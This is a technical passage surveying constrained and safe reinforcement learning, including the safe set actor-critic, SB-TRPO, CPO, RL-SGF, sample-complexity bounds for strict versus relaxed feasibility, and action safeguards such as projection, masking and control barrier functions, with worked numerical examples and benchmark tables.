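Even a perfectly damped multiplier depends on measuring violations. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting paradox, similar to one that Yang, Teh and colleagues later analysed. Most model-free methods assign a safety cost of 1 to a dangerous action and 0 to any other, so the learner receives a penalty only after causing harm. Once it stops causing harm, the penalties stop too, and it loses its knowledge of danger. Ma and colleagues conclude that such a learner cannot settle on a policy with no violations.

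The paradox doesn't arise in the two-action example because the learner always knows the exact cost of each action. If the limit is 0, the learner chooses the fast action four times, the multiplier reaches 1.6, and the learner chooses the slow action from then on. The paradox can arise with a neural network because training on recent, harmless data can overwrite what the network learned from earlier accidents.

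The argument is weaker for learners that keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they continue to train on, because old accidents stay in the buffer for some time. However, those accidents may have happened in states that the current policy no longer visits, and the buffer may contain no examples of the dangers near the policy's current route.

### The safe set actor-critic

Ma and colleagues' answer is a measure of danger that changes before any harm occurs. Their algorithm, the safe set actor-critic, uses a *safety index* $\phi$, which is low in safe states and rises as danger approaches. For avoiding collisions they use

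$$\phi(s) = \sigma + d_{\min}^n - d^n - k\dot{d},$$

where $d$ is now the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance, and $\dot{d}$ is the rate at which the distance changes. The designer chooses the positive numbers $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$. An action is acceptable if the next state $s'$ satisfies

$$\phi(s') < \max\{\phi(s) - \eta,\ 0\},$$

with a small positive $\eta$. In other words, the index must fall if it is well above zero, and otherwise it must end up below zero.

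Suppose a car is 60 m from an obstacle and approaching it at 20 m/s. With $\sigma = 1$, $d_{\min} = 2$, $n = 1$ and $k = 3$, the safety index is $1 + 2 - 60 + 60 = 3$. Coasting for 0.1 s raises the index to 5, while braking at 8 m/s² for the same time lowers it to about 2.6. The usual cost would be 0 for both actions, since neither causes a collision, but the safety index distinguishes them while the car is still far away.

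The algorithm learns how each action changes the index much as a critic learns returns, but it looks only one step ahead. It needs no equations of motion because the sensors report the distance and closing speed before and after each step. Another network assigns each state its own multiplier. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return minus the multiplier times the amount by which an action breaks the condition on the index. The algorithm can now learn about danger from ordinary safe driving, because the index rises and falls even when nothing goes wrong.

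Ma and colleagues prove that the policy and multipliers converge to a local optimum. They assume, among other things, deterministic dynamics, suitable learning rates, and at least one acceptable action in every possible starting state. If the resulting policy meets the condition everywhere and starts in a safe state, it never violates the constraint. A local optimum may be far from the best policy, and the proof gives no guarantee for the policies run during training.

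The method also requires more prior knowledge than "model-free" implies, because the designer needs some idea of how strong the brakes are to choose $k$ well. With the numbers above, even full braking at 8 m/s² cannot lower the index if the car is travelling faster than 24 m/s, so the assumption that an acceptable action exists fails.

Ma and colleagues first tested the safe set actor-critic in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot must reach a goal without touching obstacles or entering hazard zones. They used four arrangements of obstacles and five random seeds, and compared the algorithm with PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to keep cost within a set limit at every policy update. All three had a cost limit of zero but still violated it occasionally after convergence. The safe set actor-critic had a few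 violations early in training and then converged to none. Its return was lower, partly because some of the other policies took shortcuts through the hazards.

The second test was a left turn at a simulated intersection with other traffic. After training, about 0.5% of steps still incurred a cost. Ma and colleagues attribute this to other vehicles that occasionally drove into the car after it had stopped. This explanation is plausible, but it means the result depends on the other drivers' behavior, which the safety index doesn't control. Ma and colleagues then ran the trained network on a real vehicle controller connected to the simulator, without further learning on the hardware.

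### Aiming for zero cost

With a cost limit of zero, an ordinary multiplier can rise but never fall, because costs are never negative. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that this makes the result depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A small multiplier allows unsafe behaviour, while a large one makes the policy permanently overcautious. The policy can also become overcautious if high costs early in training drive the multiplier up, since it stays high after the policy improves.

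A learner can also become overcautious by reducing cost as fast as possible. Wagner and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, the learner can move to the second or stay away from it. In the second, one action is unsafe and the other is safe and earns the reward. An untrained policy sometimes takes the unsafe action, so the quickest way to reduce cost is to stop going to the second state. The policy becomes safe but never learns to go there and take the safe action.

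Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) requires only part of the possible cost reduction at each update. A trust region limits how far an update can move the policy. The algorithm finds the largest cost reduction available within this region. It then looks for the highest return among the policies in the region that achieve at least a fraction $\beta$ of that reduction. In the main experiments $\beta$ is 0.75.

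In practice the algorithm calculates one step that best improves the return and another that best reduces cost, then mixes them. Suppose the cost step would reduce the estimated cost by 4 and the return step would increase it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the update has to reduce cost by 3. The algorithm gives the cost step a weight of $5/6$ and the return step a weight of $1/6$, because $\tfrac{5}{6} \times (-4) + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 2 = -3$. If the return step alone reduces cost enough, the algorithm uses only that step.

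Wagner and colleagues prove that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, the ideal version of this update converges to the lowest achievable cost. If $\beta$ is below one, it also converges to the highest return among policies with that cost. For the version with neural networks, they prove only that a sufficiently small step reduces cost, and that it doesn't reduce the return if the two goals do not conflict too strongly. This second result assumes exact gradients, which cannot be computed from a finite batch of data. They also state that their work does not cover safe exploration and that training takes place in a simulator or controlled environment.

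### Return, final cost and cost during training

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a software library and reports results for many algorithms after 10 million interactions. The figures below compare TRPO, which ignores safety cost, with TRPO-Lagrangian. The cost limit was 25 per episode. In the first task, a four-legged robot has a speed limit. In the others, a simulated car or a simple point robot has to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with more hazards at level 2.

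| Task | TRPO return | TRPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 6,027 | 933 | 3,042 | 20 |
| Car, goal, level 1 | 36.6 | 55.6 | 27.0 | 26.8 |
| Point, goal, level 1 | 27.2 | 45.9 | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| Point, goal, level 2 | 25.6 | 202.3 | 4.6 | 26.0 |

The multiplier brought the final cost close to or below the limit in all four tasks, but the loss in return varied widely. The policy kept about two thirds of TRPO's return on the easier point-robot task and less than a fifth on the harder one. Costs can also differ greatly even when their average is near the limit. On the easier task, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 25.8, with a spread of 35 either side.

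These tables give only final costs. Zhang and colleagues also counted unsafe steps throughout training in a comparison published in 2023 with a toolkit called SafeRL-Kit. They compared a reference algorithm that ignores safety, TD3, with a Lagrangian method and their own Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). USL trains the policy with a fixed penalty and then corrects each proposed action before the agent takes it.

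| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps, final policy | Unsafe steps, all of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | TD3 | 238.5 | 12.89% | 20.01% |
| | Lagrangian | 231.6 | 0.03% | 9.05% |
| | USL | 228.2 | 0.00% | 1.77% |
| Quadrotor path | TD3 | 248.8 | 48.40% | 42.22% |
| | Lagrangian | 240.5 | 5.77% | 12.18% |
| | USL | 241.7 | 0.17% | 5.36% |
| Driving | TD3 | 0.80 | 3.81% | 6.22% |
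| | Lagrangian | 0.74 | 1.85% | 2.33% |
| | USL | 0.73 | 0.85% | 1.30% |

On the pole task, the final Lagrangian policy was almost perfectly safe and lost only 3% of the return. But about 9,000 of the roughly 100,000 training steps were unsafe.

The final policy can also be less safe than the average over training, which is a risk for an engineer who takes only that policy. In another task, where a four-legged robot had to keep below a speed limit, the Lagrangian method was unsafe in 8% of steps over all of training but in 27% at the end. The final figure also varied widely between runs.

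Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, after 20 million steps with a cost limit of zero. They report the share of episodes without a violation and a "safe reward", which counts the return of every unsafe episode as zero. Three of their seven tasks show the range of results.

| Method | Car, circle | Point, goal | Hopper, speed limit |
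|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% safe | 1.6, 68% safe | 860, 100% safe |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5, 86% safe | 1.3, 47% safe | 510, 58% safe |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11, 81% safe | 0.09, 79% safe | 72, 60% safe |
| CPO | 0.96, 99% safe | −1.3, 86% safe | 880, 100% safe |

SB-TRPO usually gave the better compromise between reward and safety. On the goal task, however, about one episode in three still contained a violation, and methods with safer policies received almost no reward or negative reward. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients limit all the methods on the harder tasks. They recommend using a safeguard when the policy is deployed, which implies that training alone has not made it safe enough.

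They also tried a looser cost limit of 15 for the other methods. On the easier tasks, the policies used up the extra allowance, but their return increased little. On the harder tasks, return rose modestly and safety clearly declined. Relaxing the limit is therefore not a reliable way to improve performance.

### What the learner gains from its failures

The learner discovers from these violations where the boundary of safety lies. A learner that always stays well away from the boundary cannot tell a dangerous state from one that its designer excluded unnecessarily.

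Ma and colleagues saw a possible sign of this advantage when they compared their algorithm in Safety Gym with the implicit safe set algorithm, which puts a safeguard around PPO. Both reached a similar return, but the safeguarded learner took longer. Ma and colleagues suggest that early violations gave their own algorithm samples with better rewards. The two learners also used different underlying algorithms, which could also explain the difference in speed.

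Unrestricted exploration also helps when the best safe policy passes close to danger. In the two-state example, the learner can discover the safe, rewarding action in the second state only by repeatedly entering that state and sometimes making mistakes. If it avoided the state from the start, it would make no mistakes there, but it would also miss the reward.

Safety constraints during training can greatly reduce the amount of data collected on violations. The safety editor of Yu and colleagues reached violation rates as low as one in 2,000 steps, up to 200 times lower than those of an unconstrained learner with similar performance. Collecting 10,000 examples of violations would take 20 million steps at one violation per 2,000 steps, but only 100,000 steps at a rate 200 times higher.

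## Safety at every policy update

A learner that meets its cost limit only when training ends may exceed the limit for thousands of episodes before that. A stricter aim is to meet it with every policy along the way. If the learner runs the policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_n$ during training, this means

$$J_C(\pi_i) \le d \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

This aim falls between safety only at the end of training and safety throughout training. Like safe exploration, it covers every policy the learner runs, but it limits only each policy's expected cost, so single steps can still be unsafe.

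Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a safety cost of 1 in any episode in which it hits a shelf, and the limit on expected cost per episode is 0.02. Training consists of 500 updates with 100 episodes each, and under every policy the robot hits a shelf in 1% of episodes. Every policy then meets the limit, with an expected cost of 0.01, but the robot still hits a shelf in about 500 of the 50,000 training episodes. Under the definition of safe exploration that Yang and colleagues use, each of those collisions is a violation.

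If the engineer lowers the limit to 0.001, the robot would hit a shelf at most about 50 times on average. That may be acceptable if the collisions only dent shelves, but not if the robot works among people.

### Constrained policy optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presented the first general method for training neural network policies with a guarantee about cost at every update. At each update, constrained policy optimization (CPO) looks for the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current one and meet the cost limit. This is difficult because the learner has to judge a new policy's cost before running it.

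CPO predicts this cost from the current policy's data. It uses the cost advantage $A_C(s,a)$, which is the extra cost to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then returns to the current policy, compared with following the current policy from the start. The predicted cost of a new policy $\pi'$ is

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k,\ a \sim \pi'}\left[A_C(s,a)\right].$$

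The formula would be exact if it averaged over the states the new policy visits, but the learner has data only on the states the current policy $\pi_k$ visits. For example, the new policy might enter a narrow corridor more often and drive faster there. The current policy rarely enters the corridor, so the prediction would give the faster driving too little weight.

The prediction is more accurate when the two policies behave alike, so CPO searches only within a trust region, the set of policies whose average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the current policy is at most $\delta$. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, here the two policies' action probabilities in each state.

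Achiam and colleagues prove that if the learner solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. The excess does not build up over successive updates, because the bound always starts from $d$ and not from the previous policy's cost.

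However, the bound can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 100, so the bound rules out nothing.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that never exceeds the limit, provided the first policy is safe. It adds to the predicted cost a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new policies. When $\gamma$ is close to one, the penalty is so steep that the update can barely change the policy. They therefore chose the trust region, which allows larger steps but gives a weaker guarantee.

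### The linearised constraint and the recovery step

Even the trust-region problem is too expensive to solve exactly for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO therefore treats return and cost as straight-line functions of the change in parameters, $\Delta$, and solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top M \Delta \le \delta.$$

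Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of return and cost, $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the cost limit, and the matrix $M$ measures how strongly each parameter change alters the policy's behaviour.

Suppose a policy has two parameters and the trust region limits each update to a length of 1. Raising the first parameter by 1 adds 5 to the return and 4 to the cost. Raising the second by 1 leaves the return unchanged and adds 2 to the cost. The current cost is 2 below the limit.

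An ordinary learner would raise the first parameter by 1 and exceed the cost limit by 2. CPO instead raises the first parameter by 0.8 and lowers the second by 0.6. The return rises by 4, and the cost rises by $3.2 - 1.2 = 2$, which brings it exactly to the limit.

These figures depend on the straight-line approximations being accurate. CPO therefore uses the earlier formula to predict the cost of the proposed step, and shortens the step until the predicted cost is within the limit. This check also uses only data from the current policy.

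Sometimes the policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region can bring it back under the limit. In the example, one step can reduce the cost by at most $\sqrt{4^2 + 2^2} \approx 4.5$. If the policy is 6 over, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores the return and reduces the cost as much as possible. The next policy is still about 1.5 over, and the agent has to run it to collect data for the following update.

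### Errors in the estimated cost

The learner also has to estimate $c$, $g$ and $b$ from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the cost limit is 2, and the current policy has a cost of 10 in a quarter of its episodes and 0 in the rest. Its expected cost is 2.5, which is over the limit. But in a batch of 20 episodes, the average cost is 2 or less about 41% of the time, and the learner then treats the policy as safe. With 400 episodes, this happens about 1% of the time.

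To allow for such errors, Achiam and colleagues constrained a quantity larger than the true cost. They trained a model to predict the probability that the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and added this probability to the safety cost. The agent then incurs some cost before it reaches an unsafe state. In their tests, this correction offset almost all of the approximation error.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots. In one task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside an area narrower than the circle. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every environment. Primal-dual training usually met the limit in the end but often exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, primal-dual training was roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the multiplier could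 respond. Most of these results are for the enlarged cost that CPO was constraining, not the true cost. In a separate test, CPO nearly met the limit on the true cost even without the correction.

Later results are mixed. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of practical planning problems such as those in operations research, found that CPO and two other trust-region methods were the most stable overall. But Wagner and colleagues, who set the cost limit to zero, found CPO overcautious. Their simulated car moved back and forth near the centre of the circle instead of driving around it, and in the goal task it avoided the area with the hazards. The recovery step may be partly responsible, since any policy that ever incurs a cost exceeds a limit of zero.

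*CSPO* (2026) notes that CPO's guarantees hold under idealised assumptions, and that trust-region methods require a lot of computation and are sensitive to approximation errors. It also describes a variant, C-TRPO, which reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies. In the tests by Wagner and colleagues, however, C-TRPO was overcautious in the same ways as CPO.

### Anytime safe gradient flow

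In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) aim for a learner that an engineer can stop at any moment and still get a safe policy. Their algorithm, Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Gradient Flow (RL-SGF), changes the constraint on each step to account for curvature in the cost.

Let $V(\theta)$ be the expected safety cost of the policy with parameters $\theta$, minus the limit, so that a policy is safe when $V(\theta) \le 0$. RL-SGF accepts a change $\Delta$ only if

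$$\alpha h V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top \Delta + \frac{1}{2h}\|\Delta\|^2 \le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $h$ are positive settings. Among the acceptable changes, it chooses the one that most improves the estimated return, less a penalty for large steps.

CPO's linear constraint has no counterpart to the last term. The term is useful because a straight-line prediction of the cost can be wrong by at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient of $V$ changes. If $h$ is smaller than $1/L$, the last term is larger than this error, and so

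$$V(\theta + \Delta) \le (1 - \alpha h)\,V(\theta).$$

If $\alpha h$ is below one and the current policy is safe, the next one is safe too. With $\alpha h = 0.5$, for example, if a policy's cost is 1 below the limit, the next policy's cost is at least 0.5 below it. In the CPO example, by contrast, the step used the whole allowance of 2, so any upward curve in the cost would have pushed it over the limit.

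RL-SGF moves the parameters as a primal-dual method would, but it recalculates the multiplier and the step size at every update, so the engineer does not have to choose a starting value for the multiplier.

The algorithm must still estimate $V$ and the gradients from episodes. Mestres and colleagues calculate how many episodes are enough to make the next policy safe with a chosen probability. This number grows as the inverse square of a safety margin, which shrinks as the policy approaches the limit and as the steps get smaller. Both usually happen near the end of training, because the policy with the highest return often lies on the limit. Each update then needs more and more episodes to keep the guarantee.

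Raising the required confidence requires far fewer extra episodes, because the number of episodes depends on it only logarithmically. Limiting the chance of any unsafe policy to 5% across 1,500 updates, rather than at a single update, at most triples the number of episodes per update.

### Safe policies during training

Mestres and colleagues compared RL-SGF with CPO and a primal-dual method in a simulated square with five obstacles and a target. They tested each method on a point that can move in any direction and on a wheeled robot that has to steer. The return is negative because it penalises distance from the target, so values closer to zero are better. The table gives the average return over the last 100 updates and the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit. Both are averages over five runs.

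| Method | Point: return | Point: safe policies | Wheeled robot: return | Wheeled robot: safe policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| CPO | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

Over the 1,500 updates used to train the point agent, RL-SGF produced on average less than one unsafe policy per run, CPO about two, and the primal-dual method about 220, even with the higher starting multiplier. The difference in safety between RL-SGF and CPO is too small to mean much in five runs. RL-SGF's advantage over CPO is clearer in the wheeled robot's return.

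The comparison may understate what CPO can do, because Mestres and colleagues ran it with a simplified trust region that treats all parameters alike. The point also began with a safe policy, which they built from the known positions of the obstacles. They had no useful safe policy for the wheeled robot, so the robot began with random parameters and was usually unsafe at first. Both CPO and RL-SGF brought it within the limit much faster than the primal-dual method.

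More episodes per update made training safer. With 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of the policies were unsafe, and with 400, none were. Over 1,500 updates, these settings use 15,000 and 600,000 episodes, respectively. The low rate of unsafe policies with 10 episodes suggests that the theoretical requirement is stricter than this task requires.

A policy that meets the safety constraint in this experiment can still hit an obstacle. The safety cost rises by a large amount for each step inside an obstacle and falls by a small amount for each step outside, so safe steps can offset some collisions. Mestres and colleagues state that, as the discount factor approaches one, the constraint keeps the chance of a collision below $\beta T$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\beta$ sets the size of the decrease. For the point, $\beta$ was 0.01 and $T$ was 50, so a policy could meet the constraint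 and collide in up to half of its episodes. For the wheeled robot, $\beta T$ was 2.5, which places no limit on the chance of a collision because a probability cannot exceed 1. The plotted trajectories for the point avoided the obstacles, but the constraint alone did not ensure this.

### The price of strictness

The number of samples a learner needs depends on whether its policy may slightly exceed the cost limit. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compared two versions of the task of finding a policy whose return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The policy may exceed the cost limit by up to $\epsilon$ under *relaxed feasibility*, but may not exceed it at all under *strict feasibility*.

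They studied problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions and a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2} \ \text{ (relaxed)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2\zeta^2} \ \text{ (strict)}.$$

The relaxed figure is the same as for a problem without constraints. The strict figure also depends on the Slater constant $\zeta$, which is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest possible policy.

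Suppose the best policy earns a return of 10 at a cost exactly on the limit, and the safest policy earns a return of 0 at a cost 0.5 below the limit. The learner has only estimates of these costs, so it aims for a cost 0.01 below the limit. It can do this by running the safest policy 2% of the time and the best policy otherwise, which lowers the average return from 10 to 9.8.

Now suppose the slack is ten times smaller, so the safest policy is only 0.05 below the limit. To keep the same margin of 0.01, the learner has to run that policy 20% of the time and loses 2. To lose only 0.2, it would have to shrink the margin to 0.001, which requires cost estimates ten times as accurate. The error of an average falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the learner would need 100 times as much data.

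The ratio between the two formulas is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the total cost is at most 100, and the ratio is as follows.

| Slack of the safest policy | Samples needed, strict relative to relaxed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4 times |
| 10 | 100 times |
| 1 | 10,000 times |

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case, though particular problems may be easier. If the cost limit is zero, there is no slack, because costs are never negative, and the strict bound is infinite. This theory therefore cannot guarantee a policy that never has an accident.

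Strict feasibility covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. During training, the learner collects data by trying every action in every state, including the dangerous ones, which is harmless only in a simulator.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) extended the results to a learner that must collect its data by acting in the environment. For episodes of $H$ steps, the learner needs about $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes under relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\epsilon^2\zeta^2)$ under strict feasibility. Strict feasibility therefore takes about $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as many episodes, a factor that again grows with the inverse square of the slack $\zeta$.

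Liu and colleagues' learner can break the limit during training, because it deliberately underestimates costs to encourage exploration. They measure violations by adding up each policy's excess over the limit and subtracting the amounts by which other policies stay below it. This measure cannot show whether every policy was safe, because one policy that is 3 over the limit and three that are each 1 under it count as no violation in total.

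The same inverse-square growth appears in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which covers tasks that run continuously without a discount. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack by the tightest constraint, so a policy that is 5 below one limit and 0.1 below another has a slack of 0.1.

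When every policy during training has to be safe, the starting policy matters too. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) compares bounds for algorithms with this guarantee, and the slack in those bounds is the starting policy's safety margin. The bounds are therefore poor when the starting policy barely meets the safety limit, even if much safer policies exist.

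### Learning several objectives without exceeding the limit

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for tasks with more than one reward. A delivery robot, for example, may have to balance speed against battery use. The user states a preference between the objectives, and the algorithm looks for the best safe compromise. It guarantees that, with high probability, every policy it runs meets the cost limits.

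The main result assumes that the learner already knows a policy whose expected cost is strictly below every limit, and knows that cost. Li and colleagues suggest a cautious, rule-based controller as the known policy for a self-driving car. The learner does not need to know the rewards, the costs of other policies or how the environment behaves, but there must be finitely many states and actions.

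In each episode, the algorithm proposes a new policy using optimistic estimates of the rewards. It then calculates the highest cost this policy could plausibly have, given the data so far. If that cost exceeds the limit, the algorithm chooses at random between the new policy and the known safe one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit.

Suppose the limit is 10, the known policy has an expected cost of 4, and the new policy could have a cost as high as 16. The algorithm runs each with probability one half, because $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 16 = 10$. It chooses a policy at the start of the episode and follows it to the end.

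The guarantee applies to the expected cost averaged over the random choice of policy, so in half of these episodes the agent may follow a policy whose expected cost is 16, well over the limit. The first episode is more extreme because the learner has no data yet. The new policy picks its actions completely at random, and the algorithm assumes the worst possible cost. With 100 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step, it has about a 94% chance of running the known policy and a 6% chance of acting randomly. This keeps the expected cost within the limit, but few engineers would accept a 6% chance of a real car driving randomly.

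Li and colleagues also cover limits on the cost at a single time step. These limits are weaker than state-wise constraints because they apply to the expected cost. For example, a limit of 0.01 on collisions at step 20 allows a collision at that step in one episode out of 100. The limit cannot be zero, because the known policy's cost must be strictly below it.

The upper bound on the gap between the returned policy and the best safe policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes. Its main term also grows as the inverse square of the known policy's margin below the limit. If the margin halves, this term becomes four times as large, and the learner needs 16 times as many episodes to return it to its original size. The actual gap may be smaller than the bound, so the learner may need fewer episodes in practice.

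Li and colleagues also allow the learner to start with a safe policy whose cost it doesn't know. The learner first runs this policy repeatedly to estimate the cost. In the example with 100 steps and a margin of 6, the bound on this phase is about 40,000 episodes, assuming one constraint, a million episodes in total and a failure probability of 5%. The learner stays within the limit throughout the phase but learns nothing about better policies.

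If the learner doesn't know a safe policy at all, it has to find one during the estimation phase and may exceed the limit while it searches. Li and colleagues prove that the total violation is at most a constant, which means that it does not grow with the length of training. The constant can still be enormous. The bound on the length of the phase is proportional to

$$\frac{H^4S^2A + nH^2}{\rho^2},$$

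where $n$ is the number of constraints on total cost and $\rho$ is the slack of the safest policy. With 100 steps, 10 states, 4 actions, one constraint and a slack of 6, this comes to about 1.1 billion episodes, before constants and logarithms. The actual phase may be much shorter, but the guarantee that every policy is safe begins only when it ends.

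## The safe environment

A limit on expected cost lets a learner run a dangerous policy occasionally, as long as enough safe episodes make up for it. A safeguard instead tests every proposed action against a model of the system and replaces those that fail. The learner then observes the next state and the reward as usual.

The learner therefore always acts in the real environment together with its safeguard. This combination is the *safe environment*. If the safeguard works correctly, an engineer can safely run any policy there, even one with random parameters.

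### Checking an action

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) describe the check as a function that returns 1 if it can verify that an action is safe in the current state, and 0 otherwise. An action passes only if every state that could follow it satisfies the constraint and has at least one action that also passes. The states with a verified action therefore form a control invariant set, and a system that starts in this set can stay safe throughout the task.

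The check may reject safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. The designer therefore needs a model that covers everything the real system might do, including disturbances. The model can still be much simpler than the system. For example, a model of a car's brakes can state that they deliver at least 6 m/s² of deceleration without describing the tyres or the road. Krasowski and colleagues consider provably safe learning inapplicable where no such model is available. They also note that designers often weaken the safety constraint so that accidents caused by other agents, such as another driver hitting the car while it is parked, don't count as violations.

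The car from the earlier example is again travelling at 20 m/s, now 34 m from a stationary obstacle, with guaranteed braking of 6 m/s². The policy chooses an action every 0.1 s and proposes to cruise. The present state is feasible, because the car needs 33.3 m to stop, so a check of that state alone would accept the proposal. But after one step of cruising the car would be 32 m from the obstacle and still need 33.3 m to stop, so the safeguard rejects the proposal.

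The safeguard now looks for the mildest braking that keeps the next state feasible. If the car brakes at rate $b$ for 0.1 s, its speed falls to $20 - 0.1b$ and its distance to $32 + 0.005b$. The next state is feasible if

$$\frac{(20 - 0.1b)^2}{2 \times 6} \le 32 + 0.005b.$$

The smallest $b$ that satisfies this is 3.98, or about 4 m/s². The car slows to 19.6 m/s and ends the step 32.02 m from the obstacle. This is exactly the distance it needs to stop, so from the next step on the safeguard allows only braking of at least 6 m/s² until the car stops.

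### Projection, masking and backup policies

A safeguard can choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, which is called *closest-point projection*. It can also switch to a backup policy, pick a safe action at random, or mask the unsafe actions so that the policy cannot choose them.

Suppose the car has only four actions. The policy cruises with probability 50% and brakes at 2, 4 or 6 m/s² with probabilities of 30%, 15% and 5%. At 34 m, only braking at 4 or 6 m/s² is safe. The car's behaviour then depends on the type of safeguard.

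| Safeguard | Treatment of an unsafe action | Chance of braking at 4 | Chance of braking at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest-point projection | Becomes the nearest safe action | 95% | 5% |
| Backup policy | Becomes full braking | 15% | 85% |
| Random replacement | Becomes a random safe action | 55% | 45% |
| Action masking | Unavailable to the policy | 75% | 25% |

Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences among the safe actions, which here are three to one. However, the safeguard must compute the set of safe actions before the policy chooses, which can take too long in a complicated scene. Krasowski and colleagues also propose a version for continuous actions, which rescales the full range of actions to fit the safe range. It requires both ranges to have the same centre, but the car's full range of 0 to 6 m/s² is centred on 3 and its safe range of about 4 to 6 is centred on 5.

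A backup policy needs only one safe action in each state, so it suits situations where there is no time to compute the others. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions. Braking rates have an obvious one, but there may be no sensible distance between "turn left" and "wait".

A *predictive filter* does not need a formula for the feasible region, because it simulates the proposed action followed by a backup plan. It accepts the action if the system ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. One step of cruising and then full braking would take the car $2 + 33.3 = 35.3$ m. The obstacle is 34 m away, so the plan fails, and the car follows the backup plan that passed the test one step earlier. Other predictive filters search for a complete sequence of safe actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. For the car, such a filter gives the same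 4 m/s² as projection.

Krasowski and colleagues compared random replacement, projection and masking in simulations of a pendulum and of a quadrotor that had to hold its position despite disturbances. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. None of the safeguarded learners violated a constraint, while the learners without a safeguard still violated constraints after training had converged.

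On the quadrotor, random replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened much less often than projection. This ranking comes from small tasks in which the researchers could compute a large safe region in advance, so it may not hold for more complicated systems.

### Control barrier functions

In the numerical example, the car used up its whole margin in one step and then had to brake fully. A control barrier function can make the approach to the boundary more gradual.

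Let $m(s)$ be a margin that is zero or more inside the safe region and negative outside it. For the car, $m = d - v^2/12$. The function $m$ is a *control barrier function* if there is a number $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 such that every state $s$ in the region has an available action leading to a state $s'$ with

$$m(s') \ge (1 - \kappa)\, m(s).$$

The system can then lose at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its margin per step. The right-hand side is never negative inside the region, so a system that starts inside stays inside. With $\kappa = 1$, the next state only has to be feasible, as in the first calculation. With $\kappa = 0$, the margin cannot shrink.

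At each step the safeguard solves the problem

$$\min_{a}\ \|a - a_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\kappa)\, m(s),$$

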